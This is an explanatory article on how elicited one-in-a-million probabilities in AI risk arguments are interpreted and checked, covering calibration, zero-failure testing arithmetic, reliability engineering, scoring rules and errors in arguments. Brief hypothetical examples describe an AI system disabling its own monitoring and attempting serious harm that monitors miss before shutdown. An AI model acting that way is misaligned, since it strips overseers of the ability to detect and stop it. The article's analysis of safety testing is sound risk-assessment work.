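# Elicited Judgments of Extreme Probabilities in AI Risk Arguments

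## What it means to ask for a one-in-a-million probability

Elicited judgments are probabilities that people or language models state when asked. Planners and regulators use them when nobody has been able to count the relevant events. Arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on them because the worst disasters under discussion have not happened. Some of the probabilities in those arguments are extreme, meaning below about one in a thousand or above about 999 in a thousand.

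Suppose a company wants to deploy a new AI system and asks a panel of specialists how likely the system is to cause a catastrophe this year, meaning an accident or attack that kills more than a million people. The panel confers and answers "one in a million". This figure doesn't come from counting past catastrophes, since no AI system has yet killed a million people. The company can quote it as proof of safety, or a critic as a reason to stop. Before either does so, it would help to know what the figure represents and whether the panel would have answered differently had the danger been greater.

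### A failure rate or a degree of belief

A one-in-a-million probability may be a long-run failure rate, meaning that out of a million systems like the one being assessed, each running for a year, about one causes a catastrophe. It may instead be a degree of belief, meaning how confident the panel is, given its evidence, that this particular system will cause a catastrophe this year. Reliability engineers distinguish aleatory uncertainty (chance in the world) from epistemic uncertainty (ignorance about the world). Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, explains the difference with a coin. The next toss is uncertain even to someone who knows exactly how the coin is weighted. Ignorance of the weighting is a separate uncertainty, which shrinks as the tosses accumulate.

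Software can have a failure rate too, even though it does not wear out, because a fault causes a failure whenever the inputs that trigger it arrive, and they arrive by chance. An AI system that answers millions of similar medical questions may well have a rate at which it gives a wrong dose, and engineers can measure that rate by counting errors. They cannot measure the probability that the system causes a catastrophe this year in the same way, because the year will end with either one catastrophe or none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* calls this difficulty the "problem of the single case" and gives the example of a coin tossed exactly once, which has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias.

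A frequency can be calculated only within a class of similar things, and the system belongs to many classes. Among all programs ever released, catastrophes of this size have a frequency of zero, but the class of systems more capable than any predecessor contains only this one case. The mathematician Richard von Mises, who defended the frequency view, concluded that "probability of death" has no meaning when applied to a single person. Other philosophers think that a single situation can have a physical tendency of definite strength, as a radium atom has a tendency to decay. Even if the AI system has such a tendency, the panel cannot measure it, so the panel is still reporting its belief.

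Bruno de Finetti, an Italian actuary, defined your degree of belief in an event as the price at which you would as readily buy as sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. If you think an event has a one-in-a-million probability, you consider one dollar a fair price for a ticket that pays a million dollars if it happens. This definition is hard to apply to extreme probabilities. The stakes must divide very finely, because a prize that divides into only a hundred parts cannot separate an impossible event from eight heads in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 256. The winner must also be alive to collect. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man in Britain placed a bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999 that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended.

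Someone whose betting prices break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. This is a reason to follow the rules, but they only make a person's probabilities consistent with one another. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that when AI researchers were surveyed on the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, their answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Any one of those answers could satisfy the rules. People often call such a figure P(doom), which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes as a subjective probability with no standard method of calculation.

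A degree of belief can also be a belief about a rate. One panellist might be 99% sure that the system's yearly rate is one in ten million, and leave 1% for a rate of one in ten thousand. The average is 1.1 in a million, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the higher rate. A colleague who is confident that the rate is one in a million would give nearly the same answer. The blogger Scott Alexander (2024), in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, sees no harm in using the same number for beliefs that rest on different evidence. He would give 0.001% both to the claim that vaccines cause autism, because of dozens of studies, and to the claim that drinking monkey blood does, because nobody has ever proposed it. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence lies behind a number can ask. That is fair, but with extreme probabilities somebody does have to ask, because a single near-miss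 would move the first panellist towards one in ten thousand and leave the second almost where they were.

A degree of belief can still be worth something. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter (2024) argues that nearly every probability in practical use is a judgment, except in quantum physics and a few well-controlled, repeatable set-ups such as dice and lotteries. Even "50–50" for a coin depends on trust in whoever tosses it, which Spiegelhalter sometimes demonstrates to audiences with a two-headed coin. On this view, the quality of judgments depends on how well they match outcomes.

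### Three senses in which the number could carry information

The panel's figure could be right to within a factor of ten. Whether it is right is a question of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, rain falls on about 70% of the days for which they give a 70% chance. Likewise, if the panel is well calibrated, about one in a million of the events it rates at one in a million will occur, but it would have to make millions of such judgments before we could learn much from its record.

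The panel's estimates could instead be useful for putting risks in the right order. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that are in fact more likely. Suppose the panel rates three systems at one in a million, one in 100,000 and one in 10,000, and the true probability is a thousand times higher in each case. The estimates are far too low, but they still show which system to delay. A panel can also have perfect calibration and no discrimination, if it gives every system the true average rate.

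Asking for a one-in-a-million probability could also mean asking for a figure that responds appropriately to evidence. If testers catch the system disabling its own monitoring, the probability should rise by an amount that reflects how much more often dangerous systems do this than harmless ones. A panel that repeats "one in a million" after every test result, good or bad, is not providing information about the system.

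Writers disagree about whether judgments about AI catastrophe carry information in any of these senses. Alexander points to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record. When they give a president a 17% chance of being impeached, other good forecasters would give a similar figure, the figure changes with the news, and about 17% of the events to which they give that number happen. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) are sceptical. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability from past cases or from a theory worth trusting. Forecasters have some of both for asteroid impacts, since astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to large ones. For human extinction from AI, they argue, forecasters have neither, and skill at predicting elections is no reason to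 expect skill at predicting extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who says 1% and another who says one in a million. The first may have the better record on everyday questions and still exaggerate rare dangers by orders of magnitude, because that error barely affects an ordinary track record.

Alexander's examples show that a probability for an unrepeatable event can be informative. But they are figures like 17% and 23%, on questions that resolve soon enough to leave a track record, and none is as low as one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies most strongly to calibration. A panel with no idea of the absolute level of risk might still rank two systems correctly, or react sensibly when a test goes badly.

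### Odds and orders of magnitude

Near zero, a small change in percentage points can be a large proportional change in probability. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1 − p), so they are 1 to 1 at 50% and 1 to 999,999 at one in a million. Adding 0.1 percentage points to 50% raises the odds from 1 to about 1.004. Adding the same amount to one in a million raises the probability to 1,001 in a million, about a thousandfold increase. If these are annual probabilities of catastrophe per system, then across a thousand systems the first change raises the expected number of catastrophes per year from 500 to 501, and the second raises it from 0.001 to about 1. Rounding to the nearest tenth of a percent, which is harmless in an election forecast, turns one in a million into zero.

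Odds are also the natural unit for updating on evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the old odds by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not.

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises a panel's probability from 50% to 91%. The same evidence raises a probability of one in a million to about one in 100,000, an increase of only 0.0009 percentage points, although the panel has learned just as much. Moving from one in a million to even odds takes six independent pieces of evidence of that strength.

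### Risk assessment, elicitation and safety cases

A panel can estimate a tiny probability in parts. Probabilistic risk assessment is the engineering method that splits an accident into component events, assigns each a probability and combines them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, date its first large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. A fault tree works backwards from the accident to the combinations of failures that could produce it, and an event tree works forwards from a first mishap through the success or failure of each safeguard. For an AI system, the component events might be that the system attempts something seriously harmful during the year (1 in 100), the monitoring misses it (1 in 100), and the shutdown comes too late (1 in 100). Multiplying these gives one in a million.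 But if whatever made the monitoring fail also blocks the shutdown one time in ten, the probability is 1 in 100,000. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one condition disables several safeguards, so analysts cannot simply multiply their separate failure probabilities. The method also assumes that analysts can list the ways of failing in advance, which Jackson and colleagues think makes it a poor fit for language models in open-ended use.

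Where no failure data exist, the component probabilities also come from people. Structured elicitation is a set procedure for collecting them, usually with briefing, separate estimates, feedback and revision; the Delphi method is one form. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use a modified Delphi process to estimate the steps of AI-assisted cyberattacks. They ask each expert for a most likely value and an interval around it, and they try out language models as additional estimators. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, reports a probability of catastrophic harm above 5% for each of 24 kinds of AI risk, more than four orders of magnitude higher than the imaginary panel's answer. The two answers do not contradict each other, because the real experts were judging the whole world's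 AI over five years and a loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In Rushby's account, a safety case starts with claims that state which losses to avoid and what failure rate to tolerate. The developer then gathers evidence about the system and how it was built, and argues from that evidence to the claims. The evidence can include elicited judgments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists structured expert judgment as one of the kinds of evidence that AI safety cases use. A reader who sees "one in a million" in a safety case therefore has to find out whether the figure came from a test, a fault tree or a panel of experts.

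### Where aviation's one in a billion comes from

The best-known tiny number in safety engineering is aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that a failure condition which would normally destroy the aircraft be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to occur during the operating life of all aeroplanes of the type. Rushby shows how a number follows from that phrase. Take a type with 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years:

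100 × 3,000 × 33 ≈ 10⁷ flight hours

Suppose that analysts find ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions in each of ten subsystems, a hundred in all. To keep the fleet's lifetime total to about one catastrophe at most, the hundred together must stay below 10⁻⁷ per hour, and an equal share for each is

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Historically, the limit came from a rougher calculation, which the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance that contains the limit, traces to the British aviation authority's work on Concorde in the 1960s. The authority took severe accidents to happen about once per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems, which gave a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all such causes together. Checking every hazard against a shared ceiling proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an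 aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided by a hundred to get 10⁻⁹ for each. The calculation no longer fits current fleets, because recent types run to thousands of aircraft with longer service lives, as Thomas (2017) notes in *Safety-Critical Systems*. The FAA has kept the figure because airliners' safety in service remains acceptable.

One in a billion is thus a requirement rather than an observed rate, and no feasible programme of testing could confirm that a piece of software meets it. It also applies to each failure condition separately. Murray and colleagues translate it into one catastrophic event every 114,155 aircraft-years, which makes the rule sound stricter than it is, because an aircraft with a hundred such conditions at the limit would have one catastrophic event in about 1,100 years of continuous flying. The FAA does not rely on the calculation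 alone. It also asks that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and it considers numerical probabilities for crew and maintenance errors unfeasible. Nuclear regulators are even more wary. Their common position, which Thomas quotes, calls for "extreme caution" towards any claim of a failure probability below one in 10,000 for a single software-based system.

### Two uses of a tiny number

In arguments about AI, some people use a tiny probability to show that a system is safe enough. A developer sets a ceiling on the yearly chance of catastrophe and argues that the system stays below it. The aviation example is easy to misuse here, because setting a strict ceiling is not evidence that a system meets it. Other people use a tiny probability to show that even an unlikely catastrophe deserves action, by multiplying its probability by the harm it would cause. With about eight billion people alive,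 a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. Jackson and colleagues find an emphasis on low-probability, high-impact risks throughout the older literature on catastrophic AI.

An estimate that is too low undermines the developer's argument, while one that is too high undermines the case for action. If the true probability is one in a thousand, the developer's case fails and the case for action becomes a thousand times stronger. If it is one in a billion, the system is safer than the developer claimed, and the expected toll falls from 8,000 deaths to eight, which weakens the case for action. Both sides need the panel to get the order of magnitude right, not just rank the risks correctly, because the developer compares the figure with a ceiling and the advocate weighs it against the cost of acting.

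## How much evidence it takes to check a very small probability

The obvious way to check the panel's one in a million is to run the system many times and count the failures. Suppose the result is as good as it can be and no trial fails. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, a run without failures has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

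(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. A thousand trials without a failure therefore give an upper limit of about 3 in 1,000, and a limit of one in a million takes about three million such trials. A single failure raises the number needed to about 4.7 million. Statisticians call the calculation for zero failures the rule of three. Drug-safety specialists use it to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no trial participant had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

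Choosing a confidence level other than 95% changes the limit. Littlewood (2007), in *Limits to Dependability Assurance*, gives the example of a program that has handled 4,602 demands without failing. Its testers can claim a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence, below 1 in 2,000 with 90% confidence, or below about 1 in 6,700 with 50% confidence. Testers can make any such claim at some level of confidence, so a regulator learns very little from a failure probability given without a confidence level.

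*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of language models. If a model gives no harmful answer to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, the 95% upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 1 in 174. With 2,100 prompts, the limit is 1 in 701. A model with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 would still have a 37% chance of giving no harmful answers in a test of 100,000 prompts. Kaur also calculates how many prompts must pass without a harmful answer to shift the odds tenfold from a given rate towards half that rate. It takes 458 prompts for a rate of 1 in 100 and 460,514 for 1 in 100,000. The same formula gives about 4.6 million for 1 in a million.

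These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Test prompts often come in families of paraphrases, and a model that refuses one paraphrase will probably refuse the others. If each family has 25 prompts and the answers within a family have a correlation of 0.1, three million prompts are equivalent to about 880,000 independent ones, by Kaur's approximate correction. The trials must also resemble real use because the same software can be much less reliable for one group of users than for another. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) extends this basic finding of software engineering to language models. A test with no failures on unrepresentative prompts puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment unless something links the failure rates in the two settings.

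How hard it is to run three million trials depends on what each trial involves. If each takes one second, they take 35 days. If each is an hour-long session with an AI agent, they take 342 years on one machine, or about four months on a thousand. But the panel estimated the probability of catastrophe per system per year, so a trial of its figure is one system deployed for a year, and a failure is a catastrophe that kills more than a million people.

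Testing also takes the fewest trials when no failures occur. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with a much easier target, a limit of 10%. The test drew sessions at random from about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions and, after each draw, computed a 95% upper limit on the chance that the next session would contain a kind of failure not yet seen. By the formula above, 29 sessions would have been enough to get that limit below 10% if none had failed. It took 3,045 on average, because the agents failed in 538 different ways and new ones kept turning up.

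### Butler and Finelli on life-critical software

Aviation faced this problem when computers began to control aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a flight computer that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure must then be about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

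Some engineers hoped to shorten the wait with reliability growth models, which fit a curve to a program's failure rate as programmers remove its bugs and then extend the curve. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli use, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, a program that handles ten inputs a second would meet the requirement after 23 repairs. But testers have to find a bug before they can repair it, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

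The other hope was redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of the program, the versions vote, and the system fails only when at least two are wrong together. If each version errs once in a million executions and the errors are independent, two versions err together about three times in a trillion. At one execution per second, that is roughly one system failure in 100 million hours. Without independence, the probability of failure in any hour could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100. Butler and Finelli point out that testers can't determine whether the errors are independent, because they would have to observe joint failures, which are as rare as the system failures they set out to measure. If the versions actually fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure. The engineers would conclude that the versions were independent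 and could rate the system hundreds of times safer than it is.

Evidence against independence already existed at failure rates high enough to measure. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Experiments like theirs can show that the independence assumption is false for fairly unreliable programs, but not that it is true for extremely reliable ones.

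Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a program receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they can finish the necessary trials in about 16 months. Butler and Finelli expect this to help only rarely, because programs with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, and someone also has to check every answer. Checking the answers seems likely to be the bigger difficulty for AI systems that write long reports or large programs.

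### What a clean record adds to prior belief

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion from Bayesian statistics. They ask what an observer should believe about a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. They assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and they begin with an observer who has no idea what the rate is and treats all rates as equally plausible. For this observer, Bayes' rule gives

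P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A thousand hours without failure thus supports an even chance of another thousand, but only 1 chance in 1,001 of another million. An observer would have to see a billion hours without failure to support an even chance of another billion.

An observer with some confidence in the developer can start from a more favourable prior, meaning the belief held before the test. Littlewood and Strigini work out which priors would let someone conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the program has an even chance of lasting a million hours. Such an observer must already have been almost as confident before the test. The starting figure is 45.8% in one of their examples and 49.9% in another.

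If a panel gives a probability of one in a million after a few thousand trials without a failure, its estimate mostly reflects what it believed before the trials. The estimate may still be right, but the trials alone don't justify a number that small, and the panel should be able to explain what does.

Littlewood and Strigini consider common sources of evidence besides testing, including the developer's track record and mathematical proof. If a method has produced n sufficiently reliable systems in n attempts, an observer who began with no opinion should give the next system a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of being reliable enough. After ten successes in ten attempts, the eleventh system still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. This calculation also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and software engineers have no accepted measure of that similarity. A proof can contain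 errors, and even a correct proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may be inaccurate. Combining a good track record with a long test without failures justifies more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini estimate that the improvement is modest.

They still consider the extreme requirements meaningful, because a limit like aviation's one in a billion makes sense for a whole fleet over its lifetime. A large fleet's operating record can also show afterwards that a system was this good, or nearly, but the regulator has to decide before the fleet has flown. Littlewood cites estimates from operating experience of about one software-caused accident per ten million hours for each aircraft system.

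### Twenty years on

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found their basic message still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but after millions of simulated trials, the main worry is whether the simulator behaves like the real environment and whether the test oracle, the procedure that decides if an output is correct, can detect a failure. Littlewood had already described a case in which a long run of successful tests reduces confidence. For one set of starting beliefs, more than 17,000 failure-free tests lower an observer's confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 from 99.6% to 66.8%, because so long a run without failures makes a broken oracle more plausible.

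They also corrected a common misreading of their work, that they had proposed a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, below which nobody could justify a claim. The failure probability that testers can support depends on the system, the evidence and the money available, and a protection system with a few lines of code is very different from a national air traffic network. Meanwhile, the requirements had become stricter. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant had needed a failure probability of one in ten million per demand, and the one for a planned British reactor needed one in a billion.

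Littlewood and Strigini said that if they were rewriting their 1993 paper, they would put more emphasis on how confident anyone can be in a claim. Some critics wanted to stop using probabilities for design faults altogether. Other people argued that because a failure probability of one in a billion can't be proved, systems should be certified without trying to prove it. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed with both groups. They thought a calculation serves its purpose if it reveals low confidence in a flight control system.

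### Grading the forecaster

If nobody can test the system three million times, researchers might still be able to test the panel by grading its answers to other questions. A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Two proper rules are widely used. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

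Suppose that events of some kind have a true probability p of one in a million, and a forecaster states a probability q of 1 in 10,000, a hundred times too high. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term applies even to a perfect forecaster. The second is the penalty for the error, here about 0.00000001 per question. For a forecaster who says 60% when the truth is 50%, the penalty is 0.01, a million times as large. The hundredfold error would decide whether many systems are safe to deploy, but its penalty is too small to appear in any published score after rounding.

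The logarithmic score is more sensitive. The gap between two forecasters' total scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between their numbers, so it can be read directly as evidence. The expected gain per question from stating the true probability is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≈ 0.0000944

Evidence of 20 to 1 against the wrong number requires a total of ln 20, or about 3.0. Dividing that by 0.0000944, the expected evidence per question, gives about 32,000 independent questions. This is nearly the rule of three: if 1 in 10,000 were correct, 30,000 questions should have produced about three events, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. Even if the smaller number is correct, there is about a 3% chance that one of the 32,000 events happens. That would shift the odds a hundredfold towards the wrong number, and it would take another 46,500 uneventful questions to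 offset the shift.

The error to fear in a developer's safety argument is the opposite one, where the true probability is 1 in 10,000 and the forecaster says 1 in a million. Under either score, every question on which nothing happens favours the lower number. The first event would expose the mistake, but that takes 10,000 questions on average. Until then, a forecaster who always answers zero has the best score.

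Nobody has a set of questions that could support such a test. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) count 6,402 questions in ForecastBench, a large benchmark for forecasting by language models. Few of those questions concern events as rare as 1 in 10,000. The questions are also not independent, since one election or pandemic can decide many of them.

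Mistakes in recording outcomes do even more harm. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% when a language model with a search tool decides how questions turned out. At 1%, about 320 of the 32,000 non-events would be recorded as events, and an accurate forecast of one in a million would look far too low. They prove a related result for a simple case in which true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a fraction η of outcomes is recorded wrongly. Forecasters then improve their logarithmic score by never going below 2η/(1 + 2η) or above one minus that value. With 1% of outcomes wrong, the best floor is about 2%, so a forecaster trying to score well would report 2% for a one-in-a-million risk.

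### Why calibration plots and averages say little

Forecasters often show their record as a calibration plot, which groups forecasts into bins by stated probability and shows how often the events in each bin happened. A thousand forecasts of one in a million should yield 0.001 events on average, so the plot will almost certainly show zero. It would also almost certainly show zero if the true probability were one in a billion, and would do so about 90% of the time if it were 1 in 10,000. Most plots also put all forecasts below 1% or 5% into a single bin, which mixes probabilities that differ by several orders of magnitude.

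A forecast can be better calibrated but less useful. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecaster looks worse on a calibration plot, because 20% of the favourites win instead of the predicted 10%, and none of the others do.

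Average scores have the opposite weakness, because common events dominate them. Paleka and colleagues describe a test with 50 questions at even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but can only guess on the even-odds questions gets an average Brier score of about 0.125. Another forecaster, who knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the even-odds questions, gets a better score of about 0.10. A 5% chance is also high compared with the probabilities at issue in arguments about AI catastrophe. For an event with a probability of one in a million, perfect foresight improves the expected Brier score by only 0.000001. A good average on a forecasting site is therefore almost no evidence about someone's one-in-a-million judgments, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that errors about rare dangers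 barely affect an ordinary track record.

### Small numbers that follow from a tested mechanism

A very small probability can be meaningful even if nobody has checked it by counting how often the event happens. In a lottery that draws six numbers from 49, a ticket has one chance in 13,983,816 of winning the jackpot. That figure comes from counting the possible combinations and assuming that the machine favours none of them, not from buying 42 million tickets and recording the results. Inspectors can test the assumption by examining the machine and by checking events that happen often. Each number should appear in about 12% of draws, and each pair of numbers in about 1.3%.

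Radioactive decay is an even better case. A radium atom has about one chance in 73 billion of decaying in the next second, but a millionth of a gram contains so many atoms that about 37,000 decay every second, so physicists can measure the rate by counting decays. They can apply that rate to a single atom because long experience shows that atoms of the same isotope have the same chance of decaying, whatever their age.

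Engineers rely on a weaker version of this reasoning for hardware. Butler and Finelli think it is reasonable to assume that processors with separate power supplies and good shielding fail independently, because the failures have physical causes. They add that nobody can prove this at extreme failure rates. They won't extend the assumption to design errors, which come from human reasoning and can affect every copy at once.

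A panel that wants to defend one in a million in this way needs components that fail often enough to count, and a tested rule for combining them. The fault tree, for example, multiplies three probabilities of 1 in 100: that the AI system attempts serious harm during the year, that the monitoring misses the attempt, and that the shutdown comes too late. Testers could stage the attempts. To show that the shutdown still works when the monitoring has failed, they would need about 300 cases in which the monitoring missed the attempt and the shutdown came in time. If the monitoring misses 1 in 100, that takes about 30,000 staged attempts, which is a lot of work but only a hundredth of three million. They would still need some 300 system-years without a real attempt to show that such attempts are as rare as the panel supposes.

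The saving comes entirely from staging the attempts instead of waiting for them, so it depends on the staged attempts being like real ones. Littlewood and Strigini recommend assigning a probability to such an assumption and, as a cautious minimum, treating the system as certain to fail if the assumption is false. If the testers are 99.9% sure that their staged attempts are realistic, this rule gives a probability of catastrophe of at least one in a thousand, however small the product of the three components is.

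## The chance that the reasoning behind a small number is wrong

Littlewood and Strigini's cautious rule treats a system as certain to fail if a key assumption is false. Readers of a risk estimate can similarly ask what happens if the whole argument behind it is wrong. Anyone who calculates a tiny probability relies on theories, simplifications and arithmetic, and the chance of a mistake in at least one of them is often much larger than the calculated probability.

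Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows for global catastrophes. They imagine a report which concludes that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the report's argument is sound. The report can only give P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, because its writers can't allow for mistakes they don't know about. They can back up a doubtful step with a second route to the same result, but judging the argument as a whole takes a further argument, which could also be wrong. A reader who has to decide what to do needs P(X), and the rules of probability give

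P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose the argument looks very solid, and the reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Suppose also that the catastrophe is unlikely even if the argument is flawed, again 1 in 1,000. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The reader should therefore put the risk at about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of that comes from the second term. If the writers improved their calculation and got one in a trillion, or even concluded that the catastrophe was impossible, the reader's probability would fall by only about 0.1%.

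The same doubts would hardly change an estimate of 10%. They also matter little when the stakes are small, since an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire isn't worth spending time on.

### Errors in theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity. The model says which bodies to include and gives their positions, speeds and masses, and the calculation turns all this into a probability of impact. The theory and the model only have to be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question. If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, and arithmetic slips are independent of the rest, then

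P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

Science has well-known failures of each kind. Lord Kelvin estimated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the Earth from inside, and the real age is about 4.5 billion years. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory, but their model ignored reactions in lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

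Nobody has good statistics on mistakes in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues look at related fields. About 1% to 2% of the drug doses given in hospitals are wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Risk analysts probably make mistakes less often than busy nurses, but not by many orders of magnitude, so Ord and colleagues consider 1 in 1,000 a reasonable error rate for a simple calculation.

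Ord and colleagues use retractions to estimate how often whole papers are seriously flawed. A 2007 study of the biomedical database MEDLINE found that journals had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. It estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this estimate as a minimum for serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted.

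The raw rate has since risen about tenfold. *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* counts 14,717 retractions among 24.5 million papers from 1999 to 2022, or 6 in 10,000. But many retractions are not due to honest mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite a finding that 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were due to unintentional error. *Characteristics of retracted biomedical research papers from Latin American institutions* attributes 21.5% of 181 retractions to unintentional error and 63% to misconduct. All these figures come from biomedicine, while the arguments at issue concern physics or AI. The figures make 1 in 1,000 a plausible chance of a serious flaw in a careful argument, but nobody has measured that chance for arguments of this kind.

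### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues applied their method to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator that CERN was about to switch on near Geneva. Critics feared it could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself.

Physicists had answered similar fears about an earlier American collider, the RHIC. Their main argument was that cosmic rays have caused such collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or stars. One influential paper used this argument to put the risk from strangelets below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the paper's reasoning. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the reasoning had a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the risk it calculated.

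After the RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because even in a universe where such disasters are common, everyone who can consider the question lives on a planet that has escaped so far. They corrected for this and still got an upper limit of one in a trillion per year.

The argument that colliders would not make dangerous black holes changed even more often. The legal scholar Johnson (2017) recounts the history in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. In 1999, physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams of theorists showed that, on certain assumptions, the LHC could. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any such black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which nobody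 has observed. The following year, a pioneer of the theory of black-hole evaporation questioned it. CERN commissioned new work, which led to a 2008 paper by the physicists Giddings and Mangano that relied partly on observations of white dwarf stars.

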